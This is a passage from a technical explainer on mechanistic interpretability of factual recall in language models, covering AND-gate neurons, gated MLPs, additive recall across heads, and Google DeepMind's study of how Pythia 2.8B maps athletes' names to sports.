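| $\text{ReLU}(m - j)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The excess combines four values into one number, so different units can have the same score. The unit in the last row responds when "Michael" appears without "Jordan", and it scores −1, the same as an OR gate. A unit that responds only when both names are absent scores +1, the same as an AND gate. It's safer to look at the four values as well as the excess.

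### Two cases out of four

Many experiments on factual recall measure only two of the four cases. In causal tracing, for example, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject and left the relation intact, which compares both cues with the relation alone. Removing the subject lowers an AND unit's output from 1 to 0 and a linear unit's output from 2 to 1. Because both outputs fall by 1, the comparison can show that a component depends on the subject but not whether it also needs the relation.

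The parts an experiment finds also depend on whether it damages a working run or repairs a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so an experimenter who damages a working run one part at a time finds every part. An experimenter who restores one part at a time in a corrupted run finds only the neuron, because restoring one word has no effect while the other is still wrong.

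An OR gate has the opposite pattern, since either input is enough to restore the output and losing only one does not change it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of self-repair as an OR gate, although the backup components usually replace only part of the lost effect (about 70 per cent in one study they cite).

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this asymmetry to sort the connections between a model's components. A connection belongs to an AND gate if it matters only when they corrupt it, and to an OR gate if it matters only when they restore it. If it matters both ways, it belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. They applied the method to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They then removed one or two connections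 into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed.

For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The results for pairs are more informative, because some of the pattern follows from how the connections were sorted: a connection counts as OR only if corrupting it alone makes little difference.

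The AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while the OR gates joined components with the same function. The number of each kind depended heavily on the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates, and another found far more ADDER gates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how common AND gates are, and it did not involve factual recall.

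### Four names and one neuron

Using a separate AND neuron for each athlete would require many neurons, so it would help if one "basketball neuron" could detect many players. The Google DeepMind team gives a short argument that this is impossible if the neuron's only input is a sum of name tokens.

Let $w_M$, $w_T$, $w_J$ and $w_D$ be the amounts that "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" add to the neuron's input, and let the neuron fire when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It should fire on two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan:

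$$w_M + w_J > \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_T + w_D > \theta$$

Adding these inequalities gives

$$w_M + w_J + w_T + w_D > 2\theta$$

The same four numbers can be grouped differently:

$$(w_M + w_D) + (w_T + w_J) > 2\theta$$

If two numbers add up to more than $2\theta$, at least one of them is greater than $\theta$. So whatever its weights, the neuron also fires on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

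This limit applies only to single neurons. A layer could have a separate AND neuron for each of the two players, with both neurons writing "basketball". It could also spread each name over several neurons and tolerate some mistakes by each neuron. Adler and colleagues found the second solution in a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, which they trained to detect any of eight pairs of inputs. Inputs 3 and 11 formed one pair, and inputs 0 and 4 formed another. One neuron served both pairs, so it also fired on the wrong combination of 3 and 4. But inputs 3 and 11 shared six neurons that raised the output, whereas 3 and 4 shared only two and also activated a neuron that lowered it.

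The argument also depends on the neuron's input being linear in the tokens, meaning that the vector for a name is a first-name part plus a surname part, with nothing specific to the combination. Google DeepMind's team studied a reduced version of Pythia 2.8B in which this is true by construction for the first of five feed-forward layers, because that layer's input is the sum of two token vectors, but it need not be true for later layers.

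Suppose an early layer contains one AND neuron for Michael Jordan and another for Tim Duncan, and each neuron writes to its own direction. The vector for Michael Jordan then has a component that the vectors for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan lack. A later neuron can read the two new directions and fire for either player but not for the other two names.

The early layer doesn't have to store which names belong to famous people. One possibility, which the team calls "hashing" after the computer science functions that scramble their input, is that the early layer gives every combination of tokens a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, even those that share a name. Later layers then attach facts to those vectors. A layer with random weights should do this fairly well, since it only has to make the vectors for different Michaels less similar. In tests on athletes' names, the team found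 that the early layers do break the linear structure, though not completely.

### Neurons that multiply

The gated feed-forward layers of recent models can escape the four-name problem without help from an earlier layer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write such a layer as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\big((Ax) \odot \sigma(Gx)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The two comparisons that each neuron multiplies use its rows of $A$ and $G$, written here as $a$ and $g$.

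The effect is easiest to see if $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged. Let the input be $x = u + v$, with $u$ for the first name and $v$ for the surname. The neuron's output is then

$$(a \cdot x)(g \cdot x) = (a \cdot u)(g \cdot u) + (a \cdot v)(g \cdot v) + (a \cdot u)(g \cdot v) + (a \cdot v)(g \cdot u)$$

The first two terms each depend on one name and cancel out of the non-linear excess, leaving the last two, which depend on both names. If $a$ responds only to "Michael" and $g$ only to "Jordan", the output is $m \times j$, an AND gate with no threshold.

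Such a neuron can also separate the two players' names from the two wrong combinations. Let $a$ be +1 for Michael and −1 for Tim, and let $g$ be +1 for Jordan and −1 for Duncan. The product is +1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and −1 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Real models usually use a curved $\sigma$ that shrinks negative numbers. With a common choice, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, the output is 0.73 for Michael Jordan, 0.27 for Tim Duncan, −0.27 for Michael Duncan and −0.73 for Tim Jordan. The signs are still right, but the response to Tim Duncan is much weaker than to Michael Jordan.

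Garcia and colleagues also constructed a gated layer with random $A$ and $G$ and a linear $\sigma$. Its multiplication lets it approximate a memory in which each stored key responds with the square of its match to the input. Suppose the memory holds Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and each shared token counts as a match of 1. Without the square, Michael Jordan scores 2 for his own entry and 0 for Tim Duncan's, while Michael Duncan scores 1 for each, so both total 2. With the square, the totals are 4 and 2, so they distinguish the player from the mixed name. This construction shows that gating can support joint lookup, but not that training leads to it.

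### When the answer needs both cues and no component does

Chughtai and colleagues define additive recall, in which no component has to combine the cues, by three conditions. First, several components must each independently raise the score of the right answer. Second, they must differ in which other words' scores they raise, which rules out two copies of the same mechanism. Third, their contributions must reinforce one another on the right answer, even if no single component ranks it first.

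Their toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" for every even number, and another could add 1 for every multiple of 3, while the score for "false" stays at 1.5. A multiple of 6 then scores 2, so the model answers "true", while 4 and 9 score only 1 each, so it answers "false". The final decision is an AND, although each circuit responds to only one property. The threshold comes from comparing the scores for "true" and "false" after all the components have finished.

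The same thing can happen with a fact. Suppose that a model chooses between "basketball", "NBA", "Chicago", "tennis" and "golf", whose logits all start at zero. The subject "Michael Jordan" adds 3 to the logits of "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago". The relation "plays the sport of" adds 3 to those of "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". With both cues, for example, "basketball" has a logit of 6 and each rival has 3, so the softmax gives it a probability of

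$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4e^3} \approx 0.83$$

| Cues present | Logit of "basketball" | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.20 |
| Subject only | 3 | 0.32 |
| Relation only | 3 | 0.32 |
| Both | 6 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 0.39 |

The subject adds 3 to the logit with or without the relation, so the cues' effects on the logit simply add. The cues seem to depend strongly on each other when their effects are measured in probability, because the subject raises the probability by 12 percentage points without the relation and by 51 points with it.

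Measuring in probability can also make additive cues look like an OR gate. If each cue added 6 to the logit of "basketball" and nothing to the logits of the other words, either cue alone would raise the probability of "basketball" to 0.99. The second cue would barely raise it further, so the excess would be about −0.78 in probability but still zero in logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda regard logits as the more natural scale because the model's components add to them almost directly, apart from a final rescaling. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They usually recommend the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus an alternative answer's.

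When recall needs two cues, the choice of rival answer affects how much each cue appears to contribute. In the example, the difference between "basketball" and "tennis" is 3 with the subject alone and 3 with both cues, because the relation raises both sports equally. A researcher who used only this measure would conclude that the relation contributes nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work, which compared one name with another and so explained how a model picks the right name but not how it determines that the answer should be a name.

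The choice of scale has changed the results of experiments on recall. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one, then restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token had the larger effect in probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect in logit difference. The last subject token's role in recall is therefore less distinctive in logits than in probability, which causal tracing uses.

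Even on a suitable scale, a component can have an excess without having combined the cues itself. If an early AND neuron writes to the residual stream and a later neuron only amplifies that output, both have a positive excess. Google DeepMind's team therefore compares the excess in a neuron's input with the excess after its non-linearity. The input is a weighted sum of what is already in the stream, so any excess there must come from earlier layers.

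Anyone claiming that recall depends on two cues jointly must therefore specify which component they mean and on what scale they are measuring it. In the five-word example, the probability of "basketball" depends on the two cues jointly, even though nothing that contributed to its logit does.

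## Recognising a name spread over several tokens

Adding up separate cues was enough to pick "basketball" in the five-word example, but it works much less well inside a name. Knowing about Michael Smith and Keith Jordan is almost no help with Michael Jordan. Names are therefore the clearest case in which a model should need its cues jointly. In the most detailed study of how this works, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. They mostly failed, but their tests rule out some simple explanations.

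### Neurons for compound words

Researchers call the merging of several tokens into one concept detokenisation. "Social security", for example, means something different from "social" or "security". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia 1B for neurons that fire on the two words of a compound together but not on either word in a different pair. A neuron for "social security" should not fire on "social media" or "national security". For each compound, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. Their examples cover 21 compounds and come from layers 1 to 3.

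These neurons behave much like AND gates, but under superposition each also responds to unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues therefore think that early layers recognise a compound through a combination of many neurons. Nanda and colleagues think this work showed that superposition matters for detokenisation but did not explain the mechanism at the level of neurons. They hoped to explain it by studying athletes' names.

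### Reducing the model to five layers

The team used Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could name the right sport for many athletes. The test covered baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt began with a solved example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, which did not favour any of the three sports. From several thousand athletes, the team kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. They set this threshold to limit lucky guesses, since a model that picked one of the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time.

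Google DeepMind's team then removed the parts of the model that the lookup didn't need. One attention head in layer 16 carries much of the information about the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. The team replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed linear readout, calculated from the head's weights and the unembedding matrix, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent.

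They could still read off the sport fairly accurately after deleting the text before the name, which left the model with little more than "Michael Jordan". The model therefore looks up the sport whenever the name appears, whether or not the prompt is about sport. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and moved the readout to layer 6, accuracy was 85 per cent. Removing the feed-forward layer in layer 1 as well lowered accuracy by another four points.

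Five feed-forward layers remained, numbers 2 to 6 (Pythia's layers are numbered from zero). In its final form, this reduced circuit identified the sport correctly for 86 per cent of a filtered set of two-token names. The team took these layers unchanged from an ordinary language model.

### How the first name reaches the surname

In Pythia 2.8B, the attention heads of layers 0 and 1 copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the lookup fails almost completely without either layer's attention.

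Feed-forward layer 0 sees only the token at its own position, so it works like a second embedding table. Write $e(t)$ for the ordinary embedding of token $t$ and $m(t)$ for what feed-forward layer 0 adds. Heads in layer 0 copy $e(\text{Michael})$ to the position of "Jordan", and heads in layer 1 copy $e(\text{Michael}) + m(\text{Michael})$. If the attention weights stay fixed at their averages, each of these copies is a linear map, here called $A_0$ and $A_1$. The vector that enters layer 2 is then

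$$x = \underbrace{e(\text{Jordan}) + m(\text{Jordan})}_{\text{surname}} + \underbrace{A_0\,e(\text{Michael}) + A_1\big(e(\text{Michael}) + m(\text{Michael})\big)}_{\text{first name}} + b$$

where $b$ is the same for every name. Fixing the attention weights in this way made little difference to accuracy on two-token names.

So attention brings the cues to one place but doesn't combine them, because one part of the sum depends only on the surname and the other only on the first name. The maps also put first names in a different part of the vector space, which lets later layers distinguish "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname.

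A linear probe on $x$ can only add a score for the first name to a score for the surname. The team's probe predicted the correct sport for about 50 per cent of the athletes it had not seen in training, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Some name tokens are rare enough to identify the sport on their own, but for most athletes the five feed-forward layers have to combine the tokens in some way other than adding separate scores.

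The first four tokens of a five-token name may already identify the athlete, and the head in layer 16 sometimes reads the sport from a position before the last token. Some names are ambiguous even when complete. For example, more than one famous person is called Michael Jordan. The team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous one or retrieves a mixture of facts that later layers sort out from the context.

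### Two hypotheses

The team started with the simplest explanation they could think of that still involved superposition, which they called single-step detokenisation. Each neuron detects a set of athletes directly from the name tokens and writes out everything that the model knows about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan could compute

$$(\text{Michael OR Tim}) \text{ AND } (\text{Jordan OR Duncan})$$

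A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire on "Tim Jordan", and for Michael Jordan it would add some of Tim Duncan's facts. But every athlete activates a different group of neurons. All the neurons in Michael Jordan's group contribute facts about him, while only a few contribute each wrong fact, so the errors mostly have little effect.

The alternative was hashing followed by lookup, which avoids the four-name problem. Early layers would separate all names in the same way, whether or not they belong to known people, and only later layers would attach facts to them.

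The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Single-step detokenisation | Hashing, then lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 to 6 | Work in parallel | Later layers need the output of earlier ones |
| Different facts about one athlete | Depend on the same neurons | Can depend on different neurons |
| Neurons that write the sport | Combine the name tokens themselves | Read a combination made earlier |
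| Sport in the early layers | Becomes readable bit by bit | Not readable until lookup begins |
| Unknown names in the early layers | Can differ from known ones | Look the same as known ones |

The team did not expect either version to be exactly true. They stated both in a strong form so that experiments could prove them wrong.

### Is one step enough?

If the five layers work in parallel, none of them should need another's output. Google DeepMind's team tested this for each pair of layers by replacing what the later layer received from the earlier one with an average, while still letting the earlier layer's output reach the attention heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when later layers lost the output of layer 2. The effect was clearer in the loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability, than in accuracy. That makes sense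 if several components contribute to predicting the sport, because losing one contribution rarely changes which sport the model ranks first.

This test has a loophole. Suppose layer 2 only doubled the surname's embedding, for every name. Later layers would have adapted to the doubled version during training, so removing it would impair them even though layer 2 had not combined anything. The result therefore rules out only the simplest form of the hypothesis.

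The team next tested whether different facts share neurons. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his sport, his team, his shirt number, the year of his NBA draft and his film *Space Jam*. At the position of "Jordan", they set each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average value, one neuron at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each right answer changed. If the same neurons retrieve everything about Jordan, a neuron that matters for his sport should also matter for his team.

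The correlations were very low for all but one of the 36 pairs of facts. The year of his draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992) were moderately correlated, perhaps only because both answers are years.

This evidence comes from only one athlete, and single-neuron ablations are hard to interpret if other neurons compensate. The five layers also have about 50,000 neurons in total. Most presumably have nothing to do with Jordan, and random variation in their effects would pull any correlation towards zero. But the team saw no relation in the scatter plots either, which is hard to reconcile with neurons that each write out all of Jordan's facts.

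### Where the names combine

The team's experiment most relevant to joint cues used the non-linear excess. The team credited each neuron only with the increase in excess across its non-linearity, so a neuron with an excess of 2 before and 3 after got a credit of 1.

They measured this for each athlete, using every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For Michael Jordan, that gives one name with both cues, about 100 with only "Michael", about 100 with only "Jordan", and about 10,000 with neither. They weighted each neuron's credit by its direct effect on the head that extracts the sport, then compared the sum with the total excess that reached the head from the five layers.

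For the median athlete, the final neurons' own non-linearities produced 23 per cent of the joint response. Those neurons mostly passed on or amplified combinations that earlier layers had made. The team regards this as strong evidence against single-step detokenisation.

The exact figure is less certain than the overall result. The calculation takes differences of differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to count. For instance, they left out neurons whose negative excess at the input rose to about zero only because the non-linearity switched them off. Pythia's non-linearity, a smoothed ReLU, also lets slightly negative values through, and a neuron could use these to form an AND that the main calculation misses. Attempts to allow for this never brought the share near 100 per cent.

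### Do the early layers hash?

These results left hashing as the more promising explanation, but a probing test also contradicted its strong form. If layers 2 to 4 only scramble names, a linear probe for the sport should do no better in those layers than on scrambled data, then improve suddenly once lookup begins. The team trained probes on 80 per cent of the names and tested them on the rest, with ten random splits per layer. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from the start, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Lookup may therefore be somewhat concentrated there, but the earlier layers already add information about the sport.

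A pure hash doesn't depend on which facts the model has stored, so it should also treat "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" alike. The team combined every first name in their data with every surname and compared the names of known athletes with the rest. Feed-forward outputs were larger for the known names, already in layer 1, which isn't part of the reduced circuit. Layer 1 seems to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, but not which sport. The difference in outputs is weaker evidence than the probe results, because an efficient hash might have a special routine for common names.

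One prediction did hold up. If a layer responds to first names and surnames separately, swapping the surnames of two athletes should leave the average of its two outputs unchanged:

$$\frac{f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan})}{2} = \frac{f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})}{2}$$

The team divided the distance between the two sides by the distance they got with arbitrary unknown names on the right. A score of 0 means the layer treats the name as a plain sum. A score of 1 means the swapped names, despite having the same tokens, are no closer to the originals than random names are.

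Most feed-forward outputs scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. The score for the residual stream, which still contains the original sum of the tokens, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

Some of this is bound to happen because a feed-forward layer is non-linear. But layers whose weights the team had shuffled at random scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers better at separating a name from its parts. This is odd for a pure hash, which was supposed to need little training, but it suggests that the model benefits from responding to names as wholes.

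The team's remaining explanation was a partial version of hashing and lookup, in which early layers mainly separate names but also add some information about the sport, and later layers reinforce that information. This explanation fits the results, but it would also fit many other results, and the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

### The baseball neuron

Although the lookup involves many neurons, the team found one with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. In a random pair with one of each, it is more active for the baseball player 89 per cent of the time.

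The model also uses this neuron, which raises the score of baseball and lowers that of football through the head in layer 16. When the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the probability of the right answer fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent. The model could still usually name the sport, so it does not rely on this neuron alone.

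This neuron seems both to amplify a conclusion that earlier layers have already reached and to look players up. Its input weights point partly in the same direction as its output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.46 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), so it responds to the kind of signal that it writes. When the team removed the output direction from its input, along with two others that raise the score of baseball, the neuron still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83 per cent of the time, so it must also use other information about the players.

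It is harder to tell whether that information is specific to each player. To test this, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still ranked the pairs correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This could mean that the neuron recognises individual players, or it could come from shared information, which the team later realised the method can leave behind. If every baseball player's vector consists of a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, even 1,500 noisy examples do not determine that direction exactly, so part of it remains after the subtraction.

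The name "baseball neuron" also slightly overstates how specific the neuron is. In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

### Why the team called the result negative

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain how the weights of the five layers implement the lookup, but gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. They could say which layers contain the lookup and what its inputs and outputs are, but not how the layers compute the outputs from the inputs.

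The team thinks memorisation may be inherently hard to interpret. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a network learn that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule to find and no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. Partway through the computation, a researcher should expect to find only the name tokens and a rough version of the answer that gradually improves. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all of the data.

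Their dataset may also have been too small. They had 1,500 facts for understanding about 50,000 neurons, which are surely used for more than recalling athletes' sports. A larger set of facts might have revealed structure that this one could not.

The team recommends treating the early feed-forward layers as a "multi-token embedding", a table that has an entry for a whole name just as the ordinary embedding table has one for a token. Researchers could then study what the entries contain and how later layers use them, without knowing how the model computes them. In a broader test on ordinary text, the team compared internal vectors computed from the full text with vectors computed from at most the nine preceding tokens. The two were similar in the earliest layers and became less similar in deeper ones. So early layers depend mostly, but not entirely, on nearby words. Distant text affected punctuation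 and words like "and" more than other tokens.

In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and suggested trying other approaches, such as transcoders. He still considers the circuit analysis one of the studies of factual recall that he trusts most. This seems fair because several tests gave consistent evidence that the five layers respond to the two names jointly, even though the project failed to explain the mechanism inside them.

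### Later attempts

Another way to test an explanation of lookup is to write the weights by hand and see whether they work. Researchers have tried this with small networks that have to memorise random labels for random pairs of tokens. In one scheme, each label has a set of neurons that overlaps with other labels' sets, and the weights keep the whole set silent whenever the input is a pair with that label. At 90 per cent accuracy, this scheme stores roughly a tenth as many pairs as training does. It proves that shared neurons can look up pairs, but trained networks evidently use a better method, and they seem to mark a label with active neurons instead of silent ones. In the same experiments, networks that simply added the two token embeddings memorised at least as many pairs as networks with attention, which fits the DeepMind team's finding that attention mostly adds the names together.

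Better tools might also make it worth returning to real models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They use gradients to trace circuits through these neurons, which would be a natural way to follow a name through layers 2 to 6. But if the network has only memorised its facts, a sparse description might still be hard to understand.

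Beckmann separates recognising a name from recalling facts about it. He calls the first step feature combination, in which "Michael" and "Jordan" produce a feature for the person, and the second feature recall, in which that feature retrieves "plays basketball" from the weights. In his idealised example, both happen in one feed-forward layer, where the first matrix detects the pair and the second retrieves the facts. This is close to single-step detokenisation, but the tests on Pythia suggest that a real model spreads the process over more layers.

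Beckmann also proposes a way to tell the two operations apart. For an output feature $k$, let $w_{ik}$ be the weight from input feature $i$. The connectivity ratio is

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A ratio near 1 means that one input dominates, which would indicate recall, while a low ratio means that many inputs contribute, which would indicate combination. If "Michael" and "Jordan" contribute equally to the feature for the person, its ratio is 0.5. But if 1,000 players have equal weights to "plays basketball", that feature's ratio is 0.001, which would wrongly indicate combination, since Beckmann counts retrieving a player's sport as recall. He mentions a possible variant that scales each weight by how active its input is on the given prompt. With only the Michael Jordan feature active, the ratio would then be close to 1.

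Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and treat the two as different levels of understanding, with a concept of Michael Jordan at one level and the knowledge that he plays basketball at the next. The probes on Pythia cast doubt on whether the model's layers divide so neatly, because information about the sport was already increasing in the layers that were still separating one name from another.

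## Subject and relation as separate contributions that add up

Once a model has recognised "Michael Jordan", it needs a second cue, the relation, to supply his sport rather than his team or birthplace. When the relation comes after the name, as in the running example, feed-forward layers at "Jordan" cannot use it, so what they look up depends only on the subject.

This lookup has to retrieve many facts at once to be useful whatever text follows, and a later step has to pick out the sport. ROME's subject-only key rests on the same assumption. The main disagreement is about how the later step works. The model could use the relation to select one fact about Jordan, or it could promote many facts about Jordan and, separately, many sports, so that "basketball" gets the highest combined score.

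### How far the argument from word order goes

The argument from word order does not apply to later positions such as "of", or to prompts that put the relation first. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, the layers at "Merkel" could in principle look up only her language.

It's not clear that word order makes much difference in practice. Geva and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that begin with the subject to prompts where it comes later, and found that information about the subject reached the final position in the same range of layers. Blocking attention to the relation did more damage when the relation came first, but they attribute this to the models' heavy reliance on the first token of any prompt. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of order on the layers that process the subject, though few of their prompts put the subject first. Both comparisons concern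 where the processing happens, and neither shows whether word order changes which facts the model retrieves.

The evidence that an earlier cue can change the lookup is better when the cue is a date. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They copied the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with the other. In all four models they tested, this raised the logit of the copied year's answer and lowered the logit of the other year's answer. The logits of answers that were right in neither year changed little on average.

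The change that a year makes to a subject's vector depends largely on which subject follows it. Niwa and colleagues used other subjects to estimate a "2010" signal common to all subjects, and it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Because the experiment patched whole vectors, it doesn't show whether feed-forward layers or attention combined the two cues. But it does show that lookup at the subject's position uses "the subject alone" only if nothing relevant comes before the subject.

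### Enrichment, then extraction

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps. Early feed-forward layers add many associated facts to the subject's vector, information about the relation moves to the final position, and attention heads then extract the requested fact from the subject's vector.

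To measure enrichment, the team collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. They removed common words and very short fragments, which left about 1,100 tokens per subject. They then applied the logit lens to the subject's vector and measured the share of its top 50 tokens that were in this collection, which they call the attributes rate. In GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of about 4 per cent. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent.

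Most of this increase depends on the feed-forward layers. When the team set the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at the last subject token, the attributes rate in layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent on average. Setting the attention outputs to zero in the same way lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge because any word that tends to appear near the subject counts as an attribute. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate therefore shows that the vector has moved towards words associated with the subject, but not that it contains each fact in a usable form.

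For the second step, the team used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to the non-subject tokens. This reduced the right answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking these tokens had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, so the information that the answer should be a sport reaches "of" before the information about Jordan.

For the third step, the team counted an extraction event whenever the top token of what an attention layer adds at the final position matched the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer produced such an event for 68.2 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. The paper bases its claim that the mechanism covers about 70 per cent of predictions on these figures. The figures for feed-forward layers were 31.3 and 41 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject reduced GPT-2 XL's attention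 figure to 30.2 per cent.

At these events, attention does more than pass on the leading candidate. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the attention layer's output, so something between the two had selected it.

The 70 per cent is a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure a share of the computation. It also leaves out every case in which several layers raise the score of "basketball" but none ranks it first, which is the pattern additive recall would produce.

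Enrichment and extraction are also less clearly separated in newer models. Hochman and colleagues took the subject's vector from the layer where its lookup was complete and supplied it to all later layers, while earlier layers received vectors for a different subject. This restored the right answer in about 56 per cent of cases in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 44 per cent in Qwen3 8B. In the other cases, the model also needed information that later tokens had read from the subject before its lookup was complete.

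### How an attention head can combine the cues

In Geva and colleagues' account, the vector at the final position acts as a query to the subject. If this query determines how strongly an attention head reads from the subject, the head combines the subject and relation cues without a feed-forward layer.

Take a head at "of" that can read from "Jordan". Its contribution to the logit of "basketball" is $\alpha s$, where $\alpha$ is its attention weight on the name and $s$ is what it would contribute at full attention. Suppose the relation affects only $\alpha$ and the subject affects only $s$. With 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the non-linear excess is

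$$\alpha_1 s_1 - \alpha_0 s_1 - \alpha_1 s_0 + \alpha_0 s_0 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)(s_1 - s_0)$$

For example, let the weight be 0.8 when the prompt asks for a sport and 0.2 when it asks for something else. Let $s$ be 5 for Jordan and 0 for someone who isn't an athlete. The head adds 4 to "basketball" when both cues are present, 1 when only the name is, and 0 in the other two cases. Together the cues add 3 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the head performs a conjunctive lookup.

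If the head attends equally to Jordan whatever relation the prompt contains, the excess is zero, and the head also promotes "basketball" in prompts about his birthplace or his shoes. Whether extraction is joint or additive therefore depends on how much a head's attention to the subject changes with the relation.

### Heads for subjects, heads for relations

Chughtai and colleagues examined this step head by head, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, including sports, countries and capital cities, and kept only facts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. For each prompt, they also listed other facts about the subject (such as "NBA" for a basketball player) and other possible answers to the question (such as "tennis"). This let them see which wrong answers each component promotes along with the right one.

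Chughtai and colleagues then sorted the heads with their version of direct logit attribution. They call a head a subject head if, averaged over all prompts for one relation, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer through that head as the relation's tokens do. A head is a relation head if the ratio is more than ten to one the other way, and mixed otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

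A subject head promotes facts about the subject. Head 17 in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan but has no equivalent effect for players of other sports. Head 2 in layer 17 promotes countries and places, such as "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan.

A relation head promotes possible answers to the question, regardless of the subject. Some of these heads promote a wider range of words than the question requires. In the Jordan prompt, the most important relation head ranks "games" first and puts tennis, football and the violin above basketball. It seems to promote things one can play.

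Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. In the same prompt, head 15 in layer 22 adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the tokens of Jordan's name and 1.03 from the tokens of the relation.

The fourth source is the feed-forward layers at the final position. Their summed direct contribution looks like that of a relation head, although they could respond to subject and relation together, since both cues are available there by the later layers. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the two tokens they promote most are "Niger" and the beginning of "Burkina Faso". They also promote "France", but no more than other countries.

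All four sources contribute substantially:

| Source | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's logit | Increase in loss without it: sports | Increase in loss without it: countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | Possible answers to the question | 24% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 346% | 375% |
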